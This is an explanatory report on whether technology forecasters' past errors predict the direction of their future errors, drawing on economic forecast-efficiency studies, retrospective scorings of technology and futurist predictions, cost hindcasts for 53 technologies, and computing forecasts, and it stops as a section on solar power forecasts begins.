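# Do past forecasting errors in a technology predict the direction of future errors?

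## What does it mean for forecasting errors to have a lasting direction?

Technology forecasting means estimating when a technology will arrive, what it will cost, how well it will work and how many people will use it. Energy agencies publish such estimates every year, aircraft makers do the same for air travel, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have offered them since the 1950s. People who compare old forecasts with what happened often conclude that the forecasters were too optimistic, so their new claims deserve less trust. AI is the usual example, because some of its founders expected machines to match human intellect within a few decades, which did not happen.

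The conclusion depends on a premise that people seldom state, that later errors have the same direction as earlier ones. Errors sometimes do persist in this way. They may also reverse, with a run of optimistic forecasts followed by a run of pessimistic ones, or cancel out, with misses in both directions that average close to zero. Which pattern holds is an empirical question for each kind of forecast, and a discount helps only if errors persist.

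### Error, bias and direction

In this report, a forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, measured in the forecast's own unit, such as years, dollars, gigawatts, or points on a test. Suppose an agency publishes a forecast each year of a certain battery's price five years later. Each year's forecast is a vintage, and the five years between publication and the target date are the horizon.

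| Vintage | Year it is about | Forecast price (dollars) | Actual price (dollars) | Error (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2016 | 170 | 200 | +30 |
| 2012 | 2017 | 170 | 180 | +10 |
| 2013 | 2018 | 145 | 165 | +20 |
| 2014 | 2019 | 160 | 150 | −10 |
| 2015 | 2020 | 110 | 135 | +25 |

The errors average +15 dollars, which is the bias. Individual vintages differ from that average by up to 25 dollars, and this variation is the scatter. Another agency with errors of +30, −30, +20, −20 and 0 would have no bias, even though its average miss would be about as large (20 dollars, against 19 for the agency in the table). Readers would have good reason to distrust its forecasts, but they couldn't use its past errors to decide whether to adjust the next one up or down.

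The agency in the table was too optimistic. Here, that means it forecast that the technology would arrive sooner, cost less, perform better or spread more widely than it did. "Too pessimistic" means the opposite. Both terms apply regardless of whether the technology benefits people. A general staff that expected a rival's new missile in five years was too optimistic if the missile took ten, even if the staff welcomed the delay. The meaning of an error's sign depends on what was forecast. A positive error in a price means the forecast was too optimistic, because the price was higher than predicted, while a positive error in speed or sales means it was too pessimistic, because the technology did better than predicted.

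The simplest bias correction is to add 15 dollars to the 2016 vintage. If the next few errors would have averaged +15 again, the correction removes the bias. If they would have averaged zero, it creates a bias of −15. If the direction has reversed and they would have averaged −15, it doubles the bias to −30.

### What could carry a bias forward

In the claim "they were too optimistic before", "they" can mean a person, a method, a measured quantity or a whole field, and a bias in one of these need not show up in the others.

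The most natural reading is that the direction belongs to individual forecasters, but this reading is often the hardest to apply because forecasters come and go. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2017) uses two long-running American surveys of economic forecasters, in which the median participant stayed for about 16 quarters. A survey record of several decades therefore covers a changing group of people. If its errors lean one way throughout, something other than personal temperament must be making the lean persist.

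A method can give errors a lasting direction. When an agency extrapolates from the same equation every year, a fault in the equation persists even if the staff change. The bias may also belong to the quantity being forecast. A price that falls faster than anything in living memory will catch out forecasters who have never met and who use different methods. Of the four, a shared field connects forecasts most loosely. A forecast of machine translation from the 1960s and a forecast of a software benchmark from the 2020s may have no author, method or unit in common. Inferring the direction of one error from the other requires a reason why working in that field, or speaking for it, would bias forecasts the same way in both periods.

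### Why a predictable error ought to disappear

Economists have studied the question most closely, because they have decades of regular forecasts of inflation, interest rates and output to score. They start from an argument about efficiency. If outsiders can see that the battery cost 15 dollars more than forecast on average, so can the agency's own staff, who can add the 15 dollars themselves. Forecasters can correct for any other pattern in past errors in the same way, leaving only errors that nobody could have predicted, which average zero and are unrelated to earlier errors. Discounting a forecast for past optimism would then be a mistake, since the forecaster has already done so.

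Two simple tests follow. Write e(t) for the error of the forecast issued in year t with horizon h, so that

e(t) = outcome in year t + h − forecast issued in year t.

One test is whether the mean error is zero. In regression form it is e(t) = α + u(t), where u(t) is unpredictable noise and α is the bias, which should be zero. The other test is whether the last known error helps to predict the next:

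e(t) = α + β · e(t − h) + u(t).

The lag of h years matters because the agency cannot know a forecast's error until the forecast comes due. When it writes its 2016 outlook, it cannot yet know the error in its 2015 forecast. The latest error it can learn from is the one in its 2011 forecast, which has just come due. For an efficient forecaster, α and β are both zero. A positive β means an unusually large miss tends to precede another on the same side, and a negative β means errors tend to alternate.

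Neither test can replace the other. A forecaster who is always about 15 dollars too low, give or take some random scatter, has a large α but a β of zero, because knowing the last error adds nothing to knowing the average. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) gives a real example that comes close. It evaluates forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1981 to 2019, taken from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. The average forecast was 0.18 percentage points too high one quarter ahead and 0.70 points too high four quarters ahead, a bias far larger than chance would explain. Yet the link between one four-quarter error and the next was only 0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so testing β alone would have missed the bias.

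By contrast, the same researchers found that the mean error in the Congressional Budget Office's growth forecasts between 1976 and 2019 was not significantly different from zero at any horizon from one to five years. The office prepares economic projections for the US Congress. Its errors included two long runs in opposite directions, with growth well above forecast in the 1990s and well below it in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Raising later forecasts to correct for the 1990s would have made the errors after the crisis larger.

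A third check goes back to Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz, who proposed in 1969 to regress outcomes on forecasts:

outcome = α + β · forecast + noise.

If the forecasts are sound, α is zero and β is one, so a forecast one point higher goes with an outcome one point higher on average. Farmer and colleagues also ran this regression and got slopes between 0.86 and 0.97 for the Treasury bill rate. For growth three years ahead the slope was 0.03, so growth was no faster in the years for which the budget office had forecast fast growth than in other years. When the slope is that low, the highest forecasts are too high and the lowest are too low, even if the average error is zero. How extreme a new forecast is then predicts the direction of its error better than the forecaster's average record does.

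### What economists found when they looked

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, put the argument in a form that can be tested before outcomes are known. He calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when it was made, and weakly efficient if it at least makes full use of past forecasts. Successive revisions of a weakly efficient forecast for the same date should be unrelated, because a forecaster who knows she will raise her estimate again next month should raise it by the full amount now. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In fifty of fifty-one tests, revisions tended to follow earlier revisions in the same direction. As the forecasters moved gradually towards the truth, their errors stayed on the same side of it.

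Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, linked the creeping directly to the errors. They regressed the error of the average forecast on its latest revision:

error = c + β · (new forecast − previous forecast) + noise.

In the working-paper version, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) estimated β at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, for US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010. When forecasters raised their average estimate by one point, inflation exceeded the new estimate by about 1.2 points on average, so they had made less than half of the needed revision. The weight they left on old information is β/(1 + β), or about 0.55. Forecasters may take in news only every six or seven months, or they may follow it constantly but give it less than half the weight they would if they were sure what it meant. The 2015 article reports similar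 evidence from other countries and other groups of people.

The direction of error that this regression detects follows the last revision, and is not a fixed lean towards optimism or pessimism. Forecasters who have been raising an estimate are likely still too low, and the reverse is true of those who have been cutting it, whatever their errors were ten years earlier. If this pattern also holds for technology forecasts, a group that has just moved its predicted date for an invention earlier would, on average, still have the date too late.

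Later work casts doubt on how stable the habit is. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Tabor describes a joint study with Roman Frydman that ran the same regression on the same survey and found a slope of 1.12 for the 1970s and 0.07 for 1980 to 2019. When they let the data choose the break points, the slope was clearly positive only between early 1972 and early 1974. They argue that a few turbulent quarters produced most of the pattern that others had taken for a permanent trait of forecasters. Eva and Winkler (2023) tested a wider set of regressions in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* and similarly found that equations that predict errors well in the data used to fit them often fail on new data. One of the exceptions is the mean bias in interest-rate forecasts, which Farmer and colleagues also measured.

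Inflation forecasts have often been biased for years at a time, but these biases have cancelled out over the long run. Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, puts the average error of one-year forecasts from 1971 to 2022 at 0.025 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.21, but he found significant bias in many five- and ten-year windows within that period. Economists of the late 1970s and early 1980s were looking at one such stretch. According to *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys*, a Philadelphia Fed working paper, the bias they found came from unusual events and vanished over a longer period, and a forecaster who had corrected for it would have made substantially larger errors.

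### Why errors may keep their direction

The efficiency argument holds only under certain conditions, which technology forecasts often don't meet. Farmer and colleagues list two conditions, that forecasters are trying to minimize their mean squared error and that they know the true model of what they forecast. One can add a third, that forecasters learn about their errors in time to act on them.

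Nobody knows the true model of a new technology, so forecasters have to learn it, and Farmer and colleagues show that this can be slow even for someone who learns flawlessly. In their model, the interest rate is the sum of two parts that nobody can observe separately, one whose changes are permanent and one whose changes fade. When the rate drops, the forecaster has to judge how much of the drop will last. Someone who grew up with stable rates will treat most of it as temporary and forecast a rebound. If the drop was permanent, the forecast is too high, and the next drop brings the same mistake. Month-to-month movements hold little information about the long run, so the forecaster corrects the belief only gradually. In their simulations, forecasters who updated perfectly by the rules of probability were still far from the truth after 70 years. Someone forecasting a technology faces the same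 problem when its price suddenly starts to fall, because they have to judge whether the fall is temporary or the start of a new trend.

The authors add that people learn quickly when a pattern repeats often, as daily temperatures do, but a technology arrives only once. A forecaster who makes a ten-year forecast every year may also issue nine more with the same flaw in the method before the first can be checked. With a thirty-year horizon, she may have retired by then.

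Incentives can keep forecasts biased even when everyone knows about the bias. A founder raising money gains from predicting an early date. An official body may care more about errors in one direction, in which case, as Croushore notes in passing, a biased forecast can be the best one to give. Suppose a shortage of power stations costs three times as much, per unit, as an equal surplus. The demand forecast with the lowest expected cost is then the one that actual demand has a one in four chance of exceeding. As long as those costs stay the same, the planner has no reason to change the approach, and the forecasts will be too high in three years out of four.

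Reputation works in a similar way on the size of revisions. Coibion and Gorodnichenko consider a forecaster who wants to be accurate but also dislikes contradicting last quarter's story, and who therefore minimises

(best estimate − forecast)² + α · (forecast − previous forecast)².

The forecaster's best choice is to move only part of the way to the new estimate, which leaves an error equal to α times the revision, plus noise. With α = 1, the forecaster moves exactly half the distance. Slow learning produces the same pattern, so the two can't be told apart from the error record alone. The authors doubt that reputation is the main cause in their data, since consumers and financial markets show much the same pattern and have no clients to impress.

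Public forecasts can be biased even if forecasters as a group are not, because some forecasters are more likely to speak publicly than others. If a hundred engineers' private guesses about when an invention will arrive scatter evenly around the truth, those with the earliest dates are the most likely to start companies in the field and give interviews, so the public record will lean towards optimism. A generation later, other people fill the same roles for the same reason, and the optimism returns. This is perhaps the best reason to expect a bias to belong to a field rather than to individuals, though it applies much less to surveys that poll everyone. The planning fallacy, which is planners' tendency to underestimate the time and cost of their own projects, may add to the optimism, as may the fact that reviewers can score only forecasts whose dates have passed.

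### Why errors may reverse

The learning model that explains persistent errors can also produce alternating ones. When Farmer and colleagues gave their simulated forecasters starting beliefs that exaggerated how long movements in the rate would last, an error in one direction tended to be followed by an error in the other. When the starting beliefs were centred on the truth, the errors showed no pattern. Whether errors persisted or alternated depended on which mistaken belief the forecasters started with, so an outsider would have had to know that belief to predict the direction.

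Overcorrection is a more familiar source of predictable errors. Bordalo and colleagues examined individual and average forecasts of 16 economic variables. For most variables, the average forecast moved too little in response to news, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko had found. Individual forecasts mostly moved too much, so someone who had just raised a forecast tended to end up too high. Both can happen because each person overreacts to the news he has seen but doesn't react to news that only others have seen, so the average still moves less than all the news together would justify. Critics can therefore find opposite faults in the same survey, depending on whether they judge individual experts or the consensus.

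Forecasters seem to overreact at long horizons, though the evidence is thin. Farmer and colleagues found that when the budget office raised its growth forecasts for four and five years ahead, growth tended to come in below the new forecast, by about one and a half points for each point of revision. Technology forecasts usually look at least that far ahead, so forecasters who respond to past optimism by pushing a date back ten years may well push it too far.

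Finally, the world can change while the forecaster stays the same. Croushore describes a cycle in which forecasters do well until an unexpected shift in the economy, then make errors mostly in one direction until they understand the shift and improve. The next shift need not push errors in the same direction. For example, a technology held back by the lack of a cheap component may take off once someone makes one, and a forecaster who had learned to expect delay will then predict dates that are too late. In inflation forecasts, these periods of one-sided error are short. Croushore (2010) found that by the time anyone could identify one, it had nearly disappeared.

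### How little a long record holds

These explanations are harder to tell apart because there are usually far fewer independent errors than forecasts. The battery agency's five vintages, for example, cover overlapping years, so they aren't five independent trials of its judgement. A lithium shortage in 2016 would have pushed up all five errors.

In a simple model, the error of an h-year forecast is the sum of h yearly surprises, which are independent and equally variable. Two such forecasts issued k years apart share h − k surprises, so the correlation between their errors is 1 − k/h. For ten-year forecasts, the correlation is 0.9 when they are issued one year apart, 0.5 when they are issued five years apart, and zero when they are issued ten or more years apart. The forecaster in this model is efficient and unbiased, but her record will still show long runs of errors on one side. Croushore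 warns that runs look longer than they are in his own chart of inflation errors, because the forecasts are issued every quarter but cover a year ahead.

Twenty yearly vintages of a ten-year forecast, issued from 2000 to 2019, are about the years 2010 to 2029. From the first issue to the last outcome, they span about three separate decades. Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of observations. If n errors have the same variance, and each pair has correlation r, the variance of their mean is the variance of one error multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Independent errors would give a mean that precise if there were only

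n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

of them. Twenty errors with r = 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9. In the yearly-surprise model the average correlation among the twenty vintages is about 0.39, and they count as 2.4.

A run of errors in the same direction is weaker evidence of bias when the forecasts overlap. If a source is unbiased, the chance that twenty independent forecasts all miss on the same side is about one in 500,000. For three independent forecasts, it is one in four. Because successive vintages of an outlook overlap, finding that all twenty were too optimistic is much closer to the three-forecast case. Treating the battery agency's five errors as independent gives a bias of 15 dollars with a standard error of 7, which suggests a real bias. Allowing for the overlap raises the standard error to at least 13.

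Asking more people does not help much either. If fifty experts forecast when an invention will arrive, and it comes late for a reason none of them foresaw, they are all wrong together. With r = 0.5, their fifty forecasts count as just under two independent forecasts, and adding more experts can never raise the effective number above 1/r, which is two.

The inflation survey covers about fifty separate one-year spans between 1971 and 2022, and economists still disagree about whether its errors have any lasting pattern. Ten-year forecasts of a technology would take five centuries to cover as many separate spans. To get more separate outcomes within a lifetime, researchers have to pool forecasts of many different technologies. Pooling can reveal a tendency to err in one direction that many technologies share, but that tendency may or may not apply to the technology in question.

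## Do technology forecasts in general, and computing forecasts in particular, lean one way?

Several research teams have collected old predictions about many technologies and checked which had come true. Most counted only how often the forecasters were right. Two also compared the predicted dates with the actual ones, and both found that events came early about as often as they came late.

### Early dates and late dates

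Both of those studies came from the Tauri Group, an American consultancy later called Bryce Space and Technology, which began scoring old forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether accuracy depended on the forecaster's method and eight other attributes. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the sample contained 310 forecasts the team could check, and that a 2012 extension contained 1,055. A forecast succeeded if the event happened close enough to the year it named, with a margin on either side of 30% of the forecast's horizon. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

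Most forecasts failed that test, but Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate how long an event would take. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, using only forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and covered economics, population, energy and natural resources as well as technology. Mullins's team could verify 435 of the 769 forecasts, and analysed 423 after removing outliers. As a whole, the long-term forecasts were equally likely to put an event too early or too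 late.

These are the most direct counts of direction available, and they don't support a general discount for optimism. But equal numbers of early and late events may still leave an average error on the optimistic side, because a forecast has to be made before the event happens. A ten-year forecast can therefore be at most ten years too pessimistic, but it can be fifty or more years too optimistic. If the event has never happened, the error can't be measured in years, although such forecasts are the clearest examples of excessive optimism.

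### What a hit rate leaves out

Other reviewers asked only whether a technology existed by a certain year. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from works, including a novel, that five authors wrote between 1991 and 2000. Four to ten senior US Army scientists scored each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as existing if anyone in the world had demonstrated a complete, tested system, offered it for sale or put it into use. The average score was 0.76.

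That result is not directly comparable with the much lower success rate in the Tauri sample, 14% for forecasts more than ten years ahead, because the two studies define success differently. Suppose someone in 1995 forecast a weapon for 2020 and armies had it by 2005. The forecast fails the Tauri test because the weapon came 15 years early and the test allows an error of only seven and a half years, but it passes Kott and Perconti's test because the weapon existed by 2020.

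The "by 2020" rule also makes almost every miss an optimistic one, because early arrivals count as successes and technologies that nobody forecast aren't on the list. Kott and Perconti acknowledge the missing technologies and call them a more profound limitation than any difficulty in scoring the forecasts. A few forecasts could have failed in the other direction, such as one that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. The rest could fail only if a technology was late or never came, so even unbiased forecasters' errors would be mostly optimistic.

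The most famous list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, published in 1967 by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. It contains 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) used a panel to rate them. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight judges rated each forecast "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" or "What?", short for "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. About 45% passed, including direct satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and excavation with nuclear explosives were among the worst rated.

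A hit rate of 45% shows a direction only if we know what rate the forecasters expected. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected at least 90 of the innovations to arrive, which makes the list far too optimistic. He also considers a milder reading, in which they gave each innovation perhaps a 65 to 90% chance, but even then they would have been too optimistic. Selection may explain part of the shortfall, because forecasters who list only the most promising innovations will include many that they happened to overrate.

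Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what followed, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. His sample included predictions that things would stay as they were, which allows a test of direction. Those predictions should have done better than the rest if forecasters generally expected too much change, and worse if they expected too little. Wise found no significant difference. He also found that technical expertise made little difference, which counts against the idea that one group of experts had a bias that another group could have corrected.

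Averages across many fields hide large differences between them. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that accuracy in Wise's data ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for the best field. In Albright's data, about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with 50% or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Kott and Perconti found average scores of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. The gap was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004, or 0.035 when half-true statements counted as failures). Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why.

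Albright suggested that by 1967 computing costs were already falling and capabilities rising steadily, so forecasters had a trend to follow. His finding is only about accuracy and doesn't show whether the forecasts leaned one way. If 80% of a list of expected inventions arrived on time, the other 20% were late or never came, and the list omits any computing inventions that the forecasters failed to foresee.

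### When the wording decides the direction

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study for Open Philanthropy, hoping to learn how far ahead people can usefully forecast. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he concludes that little can be learned from the historical record, mainly because so many forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast had "reliable" weather forecasts in use between 1972 and 1988 but gave no measure of reliability, so the scorer has to decide what it meant. Other forecasts are precise enough to score, such as a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000.

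Vagueness can change the direction of a forecast's error as well as its size. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the internet fits this description in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. The forecast was on time if thousands are enough, but too optimistic by well over a decade if billions are required.

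He also notes that long-range forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and that reviewers usually have no simple rival forecast, such as an extrapolated trend, to show how hard the questions were. He adds that even precise forecasts can be hard to check when the statistics they refer to no longer exist. These are reasons to distrust small differences between hit rates, and they apply especially to scoring individual futurists, whose forecasts are often bold and loosely worded.

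### The same futurists, scored by different people

The measured accuracy of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who has published long lists of predictions since 1990, depends heavily on who scores them. A widely repeated claim puts his accuracy at 86%, or 127 out of 147 predictions. Dan Luu (2022), in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, checked the list behind one version of that claim and scored it at 7%. Volunteers who marked Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 gave scores between these two. *Assessing Kurzweil* puts his accuracy at no more than 50%, while Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct. One group of volunteers rated 30% of the forecasts true and 57% false.

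Kurzweil's misses were mostly in one direction, whatever his true score. Luu attributes them to a habit of assuming exponential or faster growth and rounding the evidence up to match. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year every year within a decade. The actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, a delay of 18 years in a forecast made 15 years earlier. This is a clear example of a forecaster's errors staying in the same direction, which Luu attributes to Kurzweil continuing to use the same method after it had failed.

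Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them did badly. Michio Kaku, a physicist and popular science writer, scored 3%, and Patrick Dixon, a business speaker, scored 10%. Luu had to add people from memory to find better records, which he admits could bias the comparison. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, largely by betting against other people's bold claims. His record suggests that many bold claims are too optimistic, but he chose which ones to bet against.

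Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, judged a different group of forecasters more favorably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). He wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in the non-fiction of three science fiction writers. Nearly all of these predictions were for at least 30 years ahead.

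| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Share correct, technology only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 73% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 51% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 41% |

The shares leave out predictions that Arb found ambiguous. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. This makes it impossible to say how early or late the predictions were on average. Some of the marks are also disputable. Heinlein said in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. A commenter on Karnofsky's post noticed that this prediction was marked incorrect, although the first person reached orbit in 1961.

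Karnofsky's examples offer some evidence that forecasts lean toward predicting too much progress. Clarke wrongly predicted robot explorers all over Mars by the early 1980s, while many of his hits, in Karnofsky's view, amount to a warning that progress won't be too exciting. One of Asimov's best hits was also restrained. He wrote in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Karnofsky calls Kurzweil "too aggressive overall" and notes that Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 contained almost three times as many false statements as true ones.

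*Futurism's Track Record* argues, from wide reading rather than a count, that educated opinion in each period greatly underestimated what technology would eventually make possible, while futurists judged the possibilities better but expected them too soon. This would reconcile much of the evidence above. If so, the two groups could make lasting errors in opposite directions about the same invention, and one would need to know who made a forecast before deciding which way to correct it.

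### Hindcasts of 53 technologies

A fixed rule avoids most of these problems because its forecasts need no interpretation and can't be swayed by a forecaster's concern for reputation. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) applied one such rule to the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, hard disks, milk, beer and industrial chemicals. (This is J. Doyne Farmer, not the Farmer who studied Treasury bill forecasts.) They made hindcasts, applying the rule to only the data available in a given year and comparing the result with what followed.

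Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock.

In logarithms, a constant drift is a constant percentage fall. The shocks accumulate, so after a bad year the cost resumes its fall from the new, higher level and doesn't return to the old trend line. Farmer and Lafond made forecasts by measuring the average yearly change over the last m years (mostly m = 5) and extending it from the current cost. If a component's price had fallen from $100 to $60 in five years, their rule would multiply the price by 0.6 for every further five years and forecast $21.60 ten years ahead.

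Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and the last five years may have given a false impression of the drift. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and the shocks are independent, the expected squared error at a horizon of h years is

K² · (h + h²/m).

The first term comes from new shocks and the second from the misjudged drift.

| Horizon (years) | From new shocks | From misjudged drift | Total (in units of K²) | Typical error (in units of K) |
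|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 10 |

In forecasts more than five years ahead, the misjudged drift is the largest source of error. It also pushes the errors for a single technology in one direction. A forecaster who has seen five unusually good years will overestimate how far costs will fall by every later date, and next year's forecast will probably repeat the mistake because it uses four of the same five yearly changes. Over many technologies and periods, such mistakes should cancel out, as long as good and bad runs are equally common.

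Farmer and Lafond made every forecast the data allowed at horizons up to 20 years, 6,391 in all. They divided each error by the volatility of the technology's recent costs, so that errors for memory chips could be compared with errors for beer. Because the forecasts overlap heavily and are therefore not independent, they simulated many artificial data sets of the same size, with known properties, and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated range.

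The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that each year's shock partly carries over into the next year's change. In the best-fitting version, the correlation between one year's change and the next is about 0.45. Short-term errors would then persist to some degree, so a technology that has just beaten its trend would be likely to beat it again the next year. Part of this correlation may be an artefact, since many of the costs are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk produces the same pattern. The model has no carry-over beyond one year.

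Farmer and Lafond found no statistically significant bias in either direction at horizons up to 11 years, even at the lenient 10% level. At longer horizons, costs tended to end up somewhat higher than forecast, so the rule was slightly too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond are cautious about the longer-horizon result because far fewer technologies have records long enough to test it.

The absence of bias was found only among technologies that went on to improve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which had become much more expensive. A forecaster in the middle of the record couldn't have known which to drop, so someone choosing among new technologies can't assume that forecasts will be unbiased. Another limitation is that many of the series are for chemicals and come from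 a 1972 book. Experts may also do worse than the rule. Farmer and Lafond cite US forecasts of nuclear power costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested whether a different forecasting rule would have made different mistakes. Under an experience curve, also known as Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. For transistors, the drop was about 45%. They ran the same kind of hindcasts on 51 of the technologies, using the actual later growth in production, an advantage no real forecaster has.

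Even so, the experience curve did only slightly better than the simple trend. When the simple trend was too optimistic about a technology, the experience curve usually was too, and by a similar amount, because total production has tended to grow at a steady rate. For transistors, total production rose by about 79% a year and cost fell by 45% with each doubling of it. Together these imply that cost fell by about 39% a year, which almost exactly matches the simple trend. The direction of the errors here depends on the quantity being forecast rather than the method, so agreement between the two methods is little evidence that either is right.

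### Computing, one quantity at a time

Computer hardware in these data improved unusually fast, but its progress was also unusually volatile. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a cost fell, the less predictable the fall was. By the formula above, their figures for memory chips imply a typical ten-year error of a factor of eight in cost, compared with about 25% for ethanolamine, an industrial chemical. It therefore seems odd that the reviewers found computing forecasts the most accurate.

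The two findings are consistent when errors are measured in years. Memory chips became cheaper so quickly that an eightfold error amounts to less than five years of progress, while ethanolamine improved so slowly that a 25% error amounts to nearly four years. A forecaster who wrote in 1967 that computers would be cheap enough for most businesses by 2000 could be wrong about the cost by a huge factor and still be right about the date.

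Gordon Moore's forecasts of the number of components on a chip are the best known in the field, and they had little bias. In a 1965 article in the magazine *Electronics*, Moore, who later co-founded Intel, extended a trend of yearly doubling to reach 65,000 components in 1975. The most complex chips of that year came within about a factor of two of that number. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years because he saw reasons for a slowdown, and the pace stayed close to that for roughly four decades.

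People who forecast an end to this progress were often too pessimistic. In 1972 the engineers Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated how small a transistor could be and still work, and concluded that a square centimetre of silicon might hold 10 to 100 million of them. Manufacturers now fit more than 10 billion into that area. Hoeneisen and Mead had assumed materials and designs that engineers later replaced.

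The industry's roadmaps, which set out the progress that chip makers needed from their suppliers, were also too pessimistic for a while. Luu, who followed them at the time, recalls that companies treated the published curve as a target to beat, and consistently did so for a few years. Forecasts tend to be too pessimistic when their readers use them as minimum targets, at least while those readers can still do better.

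Forecasts of processor speed went from too low to too high. In its 1997 roadmap, the American semiconductor industry forecast a clock speed of 2.1 gigahertz for 2003, but by the middle of that year Intel was selling a 3.2-gigahertz processor. The 2001 edition, by then international, forecast 6.7 gigahertz for 2007 and 11.5 for 2010, but ordinary desktop processors still ran below 4 gigahertz in 2010. Until the early 2000s, engineers could lower the voltage each time they made transistors smaller, which let them raise the speed without the chip overheating. When they could no longer do so, speeds levelled off within a few years, while the number of transistors kept growing. Raising the 2001 forecasts to correct for the pessimism of the 1997 roadmap would have made them even less accurate.

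Luu remembers lecturers discussing the coming limit in undergraduate classes at a time when Kurzweil was forecasting that computer performance would grow faster than exponentially. People who understood why speed had been rising had reason to expect the reversal, which they could not have predicted from the record of past errors.

Forecasts for the largest computers were too optimistic in the following years. In 2008 a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, examined whether an exascale computer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, could be ready by 2015. The US Department of Energy later aimed for 2018. Frontier, in Tennessee, became the first machine on the public Top500 ranking to reach that speed in 2022. Heat and power consumption were again among the main obstacles. Because the errors for processors and supercomputers had a common cause, they are not independent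 evidence of a bias in computing forecasts.

Quantum computers, which use quantum states to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers, don't yet have a comparable forecasting record. Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute in Toronto has regularly asked experts how likely quantum computers are to be able to break a widely used form of encryption within various periods. The ten-year forecasts from the first survey can be checked in 2029.

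## Do energy forecasts keep missing in the same direction?

Energy agencies forecast the same quantities every year, so readers can compare successive forecasts and see whether the errors changed direction. Solar power is the best-known case. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, projects future solar capacity each year in its *World Energy Outlook*. For about two decades the world installed far more than the agency projected.

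### Solar power in the World Energy Outlook

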